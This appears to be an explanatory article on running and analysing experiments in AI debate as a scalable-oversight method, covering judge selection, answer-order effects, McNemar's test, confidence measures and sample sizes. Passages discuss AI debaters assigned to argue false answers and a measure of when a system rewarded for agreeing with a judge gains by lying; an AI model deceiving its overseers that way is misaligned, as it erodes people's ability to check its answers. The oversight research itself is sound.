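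AI debaters have changed so much that both experiments are now useful mainly as examples of how to design a baseline. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no advantage for debate, with judges right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. Khan and colleagues began their experiments with human judges a few months later and found an advantage, using a newer model and selected arguments. Both groups used fiction so that judges would start without an opinion, and Michael and colleagues listed the absence of strong prior views as a limitation. Later experiments, including those by Carro and colleagues and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used real topics and asked judges for their views before and after. This made the pre-debate judgment much more informative, but it also meant that judges had beliefs they might want to defend.

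### Judges sorted by belief

Experimenters can also sort judges in advance, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did with its mainstream and sceptical groups. They ask many people about a topic, group them by their answers, and give every group the same kind of debate. This shows whether debate works for people who start out opposed to the truth, which an overall average could hide. The screening questions can be about the general topic instead of the exact claim under debate, so that judges don't commit to an answer.

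Screening gets expensive when a belief is uncommon. To find 100 people with a view held by 5% of the population, an experimenter has to question about 2,000. The questions may also remind people which side they are on. Someone who has just answered a page of questions about vaccines may read the debate as a supporter or opponent of vaccination when they otherwise might not have.

Selecting people because they answered wrongly can make a debate look more effective than it is. Suppose that 100 people guess on a two-choice screening question and the 50 who get it wrong enter the experiment as "misinformed" judges. If they guess again a week later, about 25 will be right. Had they seen a debate in between, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that it corrected half of them. To avoid this mistake, experimenters should have some of the selected judges answer again without seeing a debate. It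 also helps to ask two or three screening questions about the same belief and select only people who get them all wrong, because people who are guessing will usually get at least one right.

### How people respond to AI after answering first

Giving an early answer may make people stubborn, because changing it means admitting a mistake. It may instead make them think for themselves before they see an AI system's output, which should reduce deference. Most of the relevant experiments tested advice from a single AI system, so they are only indirect evidence about debates.

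Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI system's opinion along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its opinion from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first.

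The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. Most of the provisional answers already agreed with the AI, but even among those that didn't, the radiologists revised only about 5%.

The radiologists who answered first may have been stubborn, or the others may have been too deferential. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on the findings where they expected experts to agree most. Radiologists who saw the AI's opinion immediately were more accurate than those who answered first when the AI was right (96% against 94%), and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Across all findings, the two groups scored 91% and 90%. Answering first therefore seems to have made radiologists more independent without making them noticeably more or less accurate overall. With only 19 participants, though, none of these differences is reliable. The difference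 between 71% and 65% had a *p*-value of 0.07, which counted as significant only because the researchers had set a lenient threshold of 0.1.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found a larger effect on deference. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. The researchers tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick, automatic judgments: people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to request it.

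On meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI help found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately found it only 8% of the time, and people in the forcing designs found it 27% of the time. The forcing designs reduced deference but didn't come close to eliminating it. They also didn't improve accuracy over all meals, which was 57% with them and 56% without. These figures combine the three forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from each other, so it isn't clear how much answering first contributed.

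In a debate one side is always right, so it matters more whether the judge's first answer was right. Reluctance to change their minds helps judges who start out right but harms those who start out wrong. Suppose a debate would normally correct 60% of the judges who are wrong and mislead 10% of those who are right. If half of the judges start out right, accuracy rises to 75%. If answering first makes all judges half as likely to change their minds, accuracy rises only to 62.5%. But if 80% start out right, the same reluctance lowers final accuracy only from 84% to 82%. Experiments on questions that judges mostly get wrong, which are the most interesting for oversight, are therefore the most vulnerable to this effect.

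Some judges will hold to their first view more firmly than others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which people's first answers to reasoning puzzles differed from an AI system's. People who had been more confident were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75, where 1 would mean no relationship). The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so the result isn't simply due to confident people having better answers. But it doesn't show that stating their confidence made people resist the AI's answer, because people who are sure of something are hard to persuade whether or not anyone has asked them about it.

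The form of the answer may matter too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave numerical estimates, first alone and then with AI advice. Their final estimates were roughly halfway between their first estimates and the AI's, slightly closer to their own. They moved towards the AI whether its advice was better or worse than their first estimate. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists had to answer yes or no, so a partial shift would not show unless it changed their answer. Similarly, a judge whose confidence in the wrong answer falls from 90% to 60% has learned something from the debate, but the change would not show in an experiment that recorded only the choice.

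Judges probably also have an anchor even when nobody asks for their view. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who read AI summaries alongside ordinary user reviews. The summaries influenced people most when they read them first. People who had already read the user reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all after reading a summary. A debate judge who reads the question and silently settles on an answer could be in much the same position, so writing the answer down might add little.

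Asking judges after the debate what they thought before it would be worse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less likely to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy helped, but they still admitted ignorance less often than people without advice. Judges who have read a debate may similarly be unable or unwilling to report that they had no idea before it. The pre-debate question should also let them say they have no idea, with a 50% option or a separate "don't know". Khan and colleagues' scale ran from 5% to 95% but did not allow 50%.

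Studies with doctors don't settle which order is better. Everett and colleagues found that 70 clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinicians gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual resources. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared a serial workflow, which built on physicians' prior hypotheses, with one in which the AI worked alongside them throughout. Accuracy improved by similar amounts, but physicians in the serial workflow agreed with the AI more, which seems to contradict Fogliato and colleagues. However, one group had only five physicians and the other six, and all three trainees were in the group of six.

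### The Solomon four-group design

An experimenter can learn what the early question does in a particular debate experiment only by testing it there. The psychologist Richard Solomon described a way to do this in 1949. The experimenter divides judges at random into four groups and asks two of them the question at the start. One of those two groups and one of the other two then read the debate, while the remaining groups spend the same amount of time on something unrelated. At the end, all four groups answer the question.

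The table shows imaginary results for a two-choice question.

| Asked first? | Reads the debate? | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 66% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 54% |
| No | Yes | not measured | 70% |
| No | No | not measured | 50% |

Among judges who weren't asked for their own view first, the debate raises accuracy by 20 points, from 50% to 70%. This is the relevant effect if judges in real use won't be asked beforehand.

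Without a debate, being asked first raises final accuracy from 50% to 54%, perhaps because some judges notice a mistake when they see the question again. But it also makes the debate less effective. Among judges who were asked first, those who read the debate score only 12 points higher than those who didn't (66% against 54%), compared with 20 points higher among judges who weren't asked first. This difference of −8 points is called the interaction. In this example it would suggest that some judges are defending their first answers.

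An ordinary before-and-after experiment consists of the top row alone. It would find a gain of 16 points, made up as follows:

20 (debate) + 4 (being asked) − 8 (interaction) = 16.

The two distortions partly cancel. If the interaction were −4, they would cancel completely, and the before-and-after experiment would give the right answer by luck.

The design also has a built-in check. The first answers in the top two rows and the final answers in the bottom row all come from people answering for the first time without help, so they should be equally accurate apart from chance. If they aren't, the random assignment has probably gone wrong, or many people have dropped out of one group.

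*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) came close to this design with 130 people and two well-known brain teasers, using ChatGPT's answers in place of a debate. People without AI help scored 33%, and people who could consult ChatGPT immediately scored 49%. A third group scored 38% answering alone first, then 67% once they could consult ChatGPT. Comparing the third group's scores before and after gives a gain of 28 points, while comparing the first two groups gives 16. Answering first apparently made the AI help look more effective, the opposite of the imaginary example.

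The study had no group that answered twice without AI help, so we can't tell how much of the third group's improvement came from having a second try at the puzzle. Debate judges also may not benefit in the same way. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and the 39 people who had answered first did so 52 times, compared with 26 times for the 41 who hadn't. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so consulting it more often was bound to help. Debate judges see the arguments whether or not they answer first, and half of those arguments support the wrong answer.

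The main obstacle to a full Solomon design is the number of judges it needs. In the imaginary example, an experiment with about 90 judges in each of the bottom two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the debate's 20-point effect. Detecting the interaction of −8 points equally reliably would take about 1,140 judges in each of the four groups, or more than 4,500 people if each judges one debate. An experiment with 200 judges per group would estimate the interaction only to within about 13 points either way.

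Experimenters who only want to measure how much the early question distorts their result can use a simpler design, in which they ask a random half of the judges for a pre-debate judgment and give everyone the debate. In the table, the judges who were asked first end up 4 points less accurate than the others (66% against 70%). The before-and-after gain of 16 points falls short of the true gain of 20 by the same amount. This comparison shows how large the distortion is, but not whether it comes from second thoughts or stubbornness. With 400 judges in each half, the estimate would be accurate to within about 6 or 7 points, which is enough to support a reported gain of 20 points but not one of 5.

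## How is the gain from a debate calculated?

The gain from a debate is the judges' accuracy after it minus their accuracy before it. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain of 16.3 percentage points. It is harder to say how much of that gain came from the debate, and whether another kind of AI help would have done as well. Debate's advantage over consultancy can be 9 or 19 percentage points in the same results, depending on which numbers an experimenter subtracts.

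### What the judges did

Carro and colleagues wrote ten questions about each of their ten topics. Besides supersonic aircraft, the topics were 3D printing of human organs, controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers, spaceflight for civilians, mirror-image biological molecules, embryo models made without sperm or eggs, exascale supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. Each question pairs a true statement with a false one of similar length and detail. For example, one question pairs the true statement that a European fusion reactor produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy with the false statement that the reactor never sustained fusion.

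The researchers wanted questions that had definite answers and that roughly half the judges would get right before the debate, so that a debate could either improve or worsen the judges' answers. They took the true statements from specialist sources but didn't have experts check them. If the answer key is wrong on a question, a judge whom the debate led to the right answer will be counted as misled.

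The judges were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Each judge went through five steps:

1. Choose between two general statements about the topic, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled nuclear fusion.
2. Choose between the two specific statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.
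3. Read a three-round debate about the specific statements, or question a consultant for three rounds.
4. Answer an attention check about an uncontroversial detail.
5. Choose between the specific statements again and rate their confidence again.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, in turns of up to 100 words, and didn't know what the judge believed. The researchers made a second version of every debate with the arguments in the opposite order, so that neither statement would benefit from always coming first.

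Of the 507 judges in the full study, 92 read a debate and then answered the same question again, and 80 did the same with a consultancy. The rest answered a related question after the debate or discussed it with other judges.

### Counting the judges who switched

Carro and colleagues report that 20.65% of the 92 debate judges went from wrong to right and 4.35% went from right to wrong, which works out to 19 and 4 people. The other counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages in the same way.

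| Condition and first answer | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right at first | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| Debate, wrong at first | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Consultancy, right at first | 23 | 18 | 41 |
| Consultancy, wrong at first | 16 | 23 | 39 |

The gain is the number of judges corrected minus the number misled, divided by the number of judges. For debate this is (19 − 4) ÷ 92, or 16.3 points. For consultancy it is (16 − 18) ÷ 80, or −2.5 points.

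The published percentages are shares of all judges, whereas the update rates are shares of the judges who could have switched in a given direction. For debate, the beneficial update rate is 35% (19 of the 54 judges who could be corrected) and the harmful update rate is 11% (4 of 38). For consultancy, the beneficial rate is 41% (16 of 39) and the harmful rate is 44% (18 of 41).

The beneficial rate means little without the harmful rate, because a procedure that changes many people's minds will have a high beneficial rate even if it changes them indiscriminately. Consultancy corrected 41% of mistaken judges and debate only 35%, so consultancy looks better by the beneficial rate alone. But it also misled 44% of the judges who were already right.

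The two rates determine the gain once the starting accuracy is known:

gain = beneficial rate × share initially wrong − harmful rate × share initially right.

The same debate can therefore produce very different gains with different judges. If debate kept its rates of 35% and 11% but only 20% of judges started out right, accuracy would rise by 26 points. If 80% started out right, it would fall by about 1 point, because there would be few judges to correct and many to mislead. The two effects balance when about 77% start out right. These figures are only illustrations, since real update rates would probably change with question difficulty. But they show why gains from experiments with different starting accuracies aren't directly comparable.

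### McNemar's test

Even if a debate has no effect, some judges will change their answers, and more may happen to switch in one direction than the other. McNemar's test estimates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed. It uses only the judges who switched, because the 69 debate judges who gave the same answer twice don't show which direction is more common.

If the debate had no overall effect, each of the 23 judges who switched would be equally likely to have switched in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 4, in either direction, would then occur 0.26% of the time. For consultancy, under the same assumption, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 16 would occur about 86% of the time.

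A quicker version divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. For debate this is

(19 − 4) ÷ √23 = 3.13.

If there were no real effect, this figure would be more than 1.96 from zero about 5% of the time, and more than 3.13 from zero about 0.18% of the time.

The choice of version can matter in small experiments. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 161 cancer patients, of whom 65 had a complete response before a treatment and 75 afterwards. The quick version gives a *p*-value of 0.033 and the exact coin-toss version gives 0.053, so only the quick version's result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The standard exact test is too cautious, while the quick one was slightly too lenient in 29% of the 9,595 scenarios the paper examined. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise,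 the mid-*p* test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. For the debate judges, the mid-*p* value is 0.0015, so all three versions agree.

Carro and colleagues report 0.028 instead, because they corrected for having run several tests. If an experimenter runs ten independent tests of things that have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one *p*-value will fall below 0.05. Carro and colleagues used the Holm correction. According to *MultipleTesting.com*, the experimenter sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Once a multiplied value exceeds 0.05, that test and all those after it count as not significant.

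With ten tests, for example, a smallest *p*-value of 0.0026 would become 0.026 and pass. If the next were 0.008, it would become 0.072 and fail, although it would have passed if it were the only test. The debate result still passes after the correction, but not by much.

### Could the judges simply have guessed again?

Judges who guess at the start may guess again at the end. If all 92 debate judges had guessed both times, about 27 of the 54 who were wrong would have become right, and 19 of the 38 who were right would have become wrong. Accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50% without anyone learning anything, and that rise is just over half the reported gain.

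This is regression to the mean, and the debate judges' low starting score may well have been partly bad luck. Across all of Carro and colleagues' human experiments, accuracy beforehand averaged 48.5%. If the debate judges would also have averaged 48.5% by guessing again without a debate, the debate itself added about 9 points rather than 16.

But guessing again doesn't explain who switched. If everyone had guessed again, 19 judges would have abandoned the right answer, and only 4 did. More realistically, half of the judges might have guessed again while half kept their first answers. This would produce 23 switches, the number observed, but 13 or 14 would be corrections and 9 or 10 would be new mistakes, for a gain of only 4 points. If switching had nothing to do with whether a judge was right, a split as uneven as the observed 19 corrections and 4 new mistakes would appear less than 1% of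 the time.

A debate could still raise accuracy by confusing only the judges who are wrong. If 38 of the 54 mistaken judges had lost faith in their answer and guessed, about 19 would have ended up right without knowing why. Such confusion can raise a misinformed group's accuracy to 50% at most. The debate judges finished at 57.6%, but a group of guessers would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The evidence that debate moved judges away from wrong answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate than chance.

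Subtracting the harmful switching rate from the beneficial one is a simple check for indiscriminate switching. The difference is zero if judges who start out right and judges who start out wrong switch equally often. It is 25 points for debate and −3 for consultancy.

This is closely related to Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing that is zero when a test's results are random. *When does debate help a weak judge* applies it to AI judges who accept or reject a proposed answer. On one set of programming problems, these judges accepted 79% of answers after a debate and 86% after a consultancy. Judges who accepted answers at random at those two rates would get slightly different scores on the measure the researchers had been using, so part of any difference between the formats could come from how readily judges accept answers. Youden's *J* doesn't have this problem, and with it the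 difference between debate and consultancy was significant in all five comparisons.

The human consultancy judges may have believed the consultant rather than guessed again. Their switches look almost exactly like guessing, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, which would be odd if they were guessing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), reviewing Khan and colleagues' experiments, notes that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Because the consultant is right half the time, judges who follow it will be corrected and misled at similar rates, just as judges who guess will be. An experimenter can distinguish the two by checking whether the judges who switched moved to the consultant's side.

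### Comparing debate with consultancy

Debate produced a significant gain and consultancy did not, but this doesn't prove that debate is better, because two conditions with nearly the same true effect can produce results on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The experimenter has to compare the two conditions directly, and there are two obvious ways to do it.

| | Before | After | Change |
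|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | −2.5 |
| Difference | −10.0 | +8.9 | +18.8 |

Comparing final accuracy gives debate an advantage of 8.9 points. Comparing the changes in accuracy, a method called difference in differences, gives 18.8 points. The second figure is larger because the debate judges started 10 points behind.

The difference in differences removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as having a second look at the question. It also removes lasting differences between the groups, for instance if the consultancy judges knew more. But if the debate judges started lower because of unlucky guesses, some of their rise was regression to the mean, which the comparison wrongly counts as an effect of debate.

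The 10-point gap may have several causes. In the consultancy group, 48 judges started with the correct general belief about their topic and 32 with the false one, while the debate group was almost evenly split, at 47 and 45. This difference explains only about 2 points, since an evenly split consultancy group would have started at about 49%. The groups may also have differed in other ways. Carro and colleagues say they assigned people to questions at random, but don't say they assigned them to debate or consultancy at random. Pay also differed, averaging £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. Finally, the gap may be due to chance, since two groups of this size drawn from the same population would differ by at least 10 points about one time in five.

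A reasonable compromise is to compare the groups as if they had the same initial accuracy. If half the judges in each group had been right at first, and judges had switched answers at the observed rates, final accuracy would have been 62.3% after debate and 48.6% after consultancy. Debate's advantage of about 14 points is probably the fairest single estimate.

These estimates are all imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to 24 points for the difference in final accuracy, from 2 to 36 for the difference in differences, and from just above 0 to 27 for the compromise. The intervals are not adjusted for multiple tests. The results favour debate over consultancy, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for debate's own before-and-after gain.

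Part of any advantage debate shows over consultancy comes from how the comparison is set up. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a debate judge always hears the case for the truth, while half of consultancy judges hear only the case for the falsehood. In their small test, which used 100 school mathematics problems and an AI judge, consultancy gave AI systems less incentive to be truthful than rewarding them for agreeing with the unaided judge. Beating consultancy is therefore fairly weak evidence that a debate is worth holding, and the before-and-after gain is more informative.

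### Measures that use confidence

If judges give probabilities, an experimenter can also measure how far each one moved, even when the verdict stays the same.

Take a judge who gives the right answer a 40% chance before the debate and a 70% chance afterwards. The odds rise from 40:60 to 70:30, which makes them 3.5 times higher. In other words, the judge has treated the debate as evidence that was 3.5 times as likely to appear if the answer was right as if it was wrong. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the odds, so that equally strong evidence for and against an answer cancels out:

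ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) − ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 0.85 − (−0.41) = 1.25.

The same judge's Brier score falls from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.3² = 0.09, an improvement of 0.27. The table compares this judge with three others.

| Probability given to the right answer | Change in verdict | Change in log-odds | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 70% | Wrong to right | +1.25 | 0.27 |
| 45% to 55% | Wrong to right | +0.40 | 0.10 |
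| 55% to 95% | None | +2.74 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 99% | None | +2.40 | 0.01 |

The measures differ most for the judge who goes from 90% to 99%. In log-odds this is nearly twice the change from 40% to 70%, because it takes strong evidence to eliminate nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The Brier score hardly changes, since the judge was already close to the truth. Log-odds are better for measuring how persuasive the debate was, and the Brier score is better for measuring how much the judgments improved. Log-odds also become infinite at 0% and 100%, so a single judge who claims certainty can make an average meaningless unless the experimenter limits the scale.

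Sudhir and colleagues measure how well a procedure rewards honesty. They take the log of the probability the judge gives the true answer when an AI system argues for it, and subtract the log of the probability the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that. If these probabilities are 80% and 60%, the system's advantage from telling the truth is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) = 0.29. In a debate where identical debaters write at the same time, the judge sees the same exchange whichever answer the system argues for, so the advantage equals the judge's log-odds on the true answer.

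For the judge in the first row, it is −0.41 unaided, which means that a system rewarded for agreeing with the judge would do better to lie. After the debate, it is 0.85. The change of 1.25 therefore also measures how much the debate improved the incentive to be honest.

Sudhir and colleagues object to evaluating procedures by accuracy mainly because a very bad procedure can score well. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it picked the correct one over 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever it argued would therefore be over 90% accurate and might show a large gain, but would offer no protection against a system that lied. This judge scores zero on their measure, because the system can persuade the judge of either answer equally easily.

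Carro and colleagues' confidence ratings aren't probabilities, so neither calculation applies to them exactly. Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debates. It rose more after consultancies, by 16 points, even though accuracy fell slightly. If every judge had given the group's average rating and meant it as a probability, the Brier score would have improved from 0.27 to 0.25 after debates and worsened from 0.25 to 0.31 after consultancies. A judge who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

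### Which judges to count

All these calculations depend on which judges stay in the data. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, excluding those who failed the attention check or finished suspiciously fast.

Because the attention check came after the debate, it may have excluded people who read the debate but were confused by it, as well as people who didn't read it. The remaining judges would then be those who followed the arguments best. If the debate condition lost people at the average rate, it began with about 125 judges. If the 33 missing judges had shown no net improvement, the gain for the whole group would have been 12 points instead of 16. An experimenter can avoid this problem by checking attention before the debate, or at least reveal it by reporting the gain with and without the excluded judges.

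Carro and colleagues also wanted similar numbers of judges with correct and false general beliefs, so they randomly removed some members of any group that was too large. This doesn't distort the results within either group, but the average for all judges then represents an evenly split population instead of the public. Weighting the two groups equally would have the same effect without discarding anyone's answers.

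Another complication is that judges' answers may be related to one another. McNemar's test treats every judge as a separate piece of evidence, but two people who read about the same topic may both succeed because that topic is easy to explain. Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it by dividing the number of judgments by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of judgments in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between judgments in the same cluster.

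Carro and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.04 within a topic among AI judges working alone, and considered this small enough to ignore. But with about nine human judges per topic, a correlation of 0.04 would mean that 92 judges provide as much information as about 69 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the debate gain would widen from 7–26 points to about 5–27. That wouldn't change the conclusion here, but it could easily change the conclusion for a smaller gain.

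Clustering matters more when each person judges several debates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* analysed 448 debate sessions, an average of 8.8 per participant, which implies about 51 participants. If the correlation between one person's judgments were 0.1, the 448 sessions would provide as much information as about 250 independent ones.

### How many judges does an experiment need?

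The number of judges needed to detect a gain depends on its size and on how many judges switch. Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided*, an online calculator, uses a formula from the statistician R. J. Connor. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, it is

*n* = [(1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *g*²)) ÷ *g*]²,

where *s* is the share of judges who switch in either direction and *g* is the gain. If a quarter of judges switch and the gain is 10 points, 17.5% go from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. Then *n* = [(0.98 + 0.41) ÷ 0.1]², or about 194 judges.

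| Share who switch | Gain | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.3 points | 72 |
| 25% | 10 points | 194 |
| 25% | 5 points | 783 |
| 42.5% | 10 points | 332 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of judges needed to detect it. The last row uses the share of Carro and colleagues' consultancy judges who switched answers. When many judges change their answers in both directions, the same net gain is harder to distinguish from chance.

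Correcting for multiple tests further raises the number of judges needed. Under the Holm correction, the strongest of ten results must have a p-value of 0.005 or less, instead of 0.05. Detecting a 10-point gain at that threshold takes about 330 judges instead of 194.

Researchers can do a similar calculation in the free program G\*Power. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that the user enters the share of judges who switch and an odds ratio, which here is the number of switches in one direction divided by the number in the other (17.5 ÷ 7.5, or 2.3). Other programs may give slightly different answers because several formulas are in use. *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* compares four that differ mainly in how they estimate the variance. Uncertainty about how many judges will switch usually matters far more than the choice of formula,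 so a small pilot experiment helps more than a more exact formula.

Carro and colleagues also used G\*Power, but to plan for a different comparison. They calculated that 200 people, 40 in each of five conditions, would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference in how the conditions affected judges with correct and false beliefs. With 40 judges, a quarter of whom switch, a before-and-after gain would have to be at least 21 or 22 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. They ended up with 92 debate judges, enough to detect a gain of about 14 points with the same probability, before any correction for multiple tests.

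Comparing two gains takes even more judges, because chance affects both. If judges switched as often as they did in this experiment, a researcher would need about 520 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the gains from debate and consultancy.

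## Whom does debate help: judges who start out right, wrong or unsure?

A debate can raise accuracy only by correcting judges who start out wrong, because those who start out right can only stay right or switch to a wrong answer. So if experimenters sort judges by their first answer, the mistaken ones are bound to look like the main beneficiaries. Experimenters can learn more by sorting judges by something else measured beforehand, such as their confidence or their general beliefs about the topic, and checking whether some mistaken judges are harder to correct than others.

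There is good reason to expect this, because people tend to accept evidence that fits their beliefs and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. Carro and colleagues cite the classic 1979 paper in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two conflicting studies. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. A debate also presents two conflicting cases, so it might make mistaken judges more confident without correcting them.

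### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers sought judges with firm and opposing views. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks, and chose 68 judges from the 158 who gave clear and consistent answers. Half of the judges had mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

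In each session, a judge read a claim, such as that pregnant women with coronavirus have an increased risk of severe illness. The judge said whether it was true or false and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Three rounds of debate or consultancy followed, and the judge had to write a short response in each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the AI roles. The AI systems could cite misinformation as well as reliable sources, so the side arguing for the wrong answer also had sources to cite. Finally, the judge gave a new verdict and confidence rating. The researchers analysed 448 consultancies and 448 debates, each lasting about 11 minutes.

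Judges were right after 70.1% of debates, about 10 percentage points more often than after consultancies. The abstract reports a larger improvement for mainstream judges, up to 15.2%, which also compares accuracy after debates with accuracy after consultancies. Debate made mainstream judges 6.9 points more accurate than they had been on their own, about the same gain as the sceptics'. Consultancy made them about 8 points less accurate, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

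The corresponding gap for sceptics was only 4.7 points. Since both groups gained about equally from debate, this suggests that consultancy was worse for people with mainstream views. It doesn't show that debate works better for them. Perhaps people who trust official advice also trust a confident AI adviser, though the study didn't test this.

Even the difference between the groups may be due to chance. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the odds of a correct verdict by an estimated 1.55 times as much for mainstream judges as for sceptics. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

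The gain of 6.9 points is also imprecise. If a quarter of the verdicts changed, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, a confidence interval based on the 232 mainstream debate sessions would run from about half a point to 13 points. It would be wider still after accounting for each judge contributing almost nine sessions.

The comparison with consultancy may also exaggerate debate's advantage, because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges don't seem to have known more about the claims beforehand, since initial Brier scores were almost the same in both conditions, but careful readers could still learn more from the same arguments.

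The abstract also reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to the appendix, the climate experiments used only AI judges, so the evidence about human judges comes from the COVID-19 experiments.

### Confidence that moves towards the truth

Judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. Judges started out slightly worse than someone who always answers 50%, which scores 0.25, and they beat that score only after debates.

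As in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though, the confidence ratings may not be probabilities. A judge who is guessing and enters 10 has an expected Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for entering 50, so some of the improvement after debates could come from judges who stopped using very low numbers. But the same change would also have improved the scores after consultancies, which got worse.

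Another measure is the truth-aligned confidence shift. Suppose a judge's confidence that the claim about pregnant women is false drops from 80 out of 100 to 55 after a debate. The claim is true, so the shift is 25 points. If the judge's confidence had risen to 95 instead, the shift would have been −15.

An experimenter can include judges who change sides by counting confidence in a wrong answer as negative. A judge who goes from 80 on the wrong answer to 60 on the right one then moves from −80 to +60, a shift of 140. The average shift gives no extra weight to a change of verdict. A judge who corrects a mistake by going from −5 to +5 adds less to the average than one who was already right and goes from 60 to 90.

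### Are judges with false general beliefs harder to correct?

Carro and colleagues grouped judges by whether their general belief about a topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, was true or false. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 debate judges whose general belief was true, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 whose belief was false. The second gain is almost three times as large, which seems to suggest that debate helps people with mistaken views most.

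The table, calculated from the published percentages, gives a different impression.

| General belief | Corrected by debate | Misled by debate | Corrected by consultancy | Misled by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| False | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

Debate corrected about a third of the judges who started out wrong, whether or not they held the false general belief. The group that held it gained more mainly because 80% of them started out wrong, compared with 38% of the other judges.

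The debates show no sign that a false general belief made judges harder to correct, as we would expect if biased assimilation were strong. But with so few mistaken judges, the true difference between the two correction rates could easily be 20 points in either direction. Carro and colleagues also chose topics on which people would have weak prior beliefs, and few people care much whether exascale computers exist. The COVID-19 results are more reassuring, since sceptics gained about as much from debate as anyone else.

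Consultancy looks more like biased assimilation. Consultants corrected 53% of mistaken judges who held the true general belief but only 30% of those who held the false one. They also misled judges with the false belief more often. Judges apparently believed a consultant more readily when the answer fitted their view of the topic, although these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A debate may reduce this problem because an opponent brings up evidence that the judge would not have looked for. In the COVID-19 study, two AI models searched the arguments for persuasion strategies, and the most common was presenting conflicting evidence. They found it for 67% of the claims in debates with both groups of judges, and for 43% to 56% in consultancies. Carro and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which people read debates between AI personas on controversial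 issues. The debates changed people's beliefs no more than conventional search results did, but they gave some protection to people strongly prone to confirmation bias.

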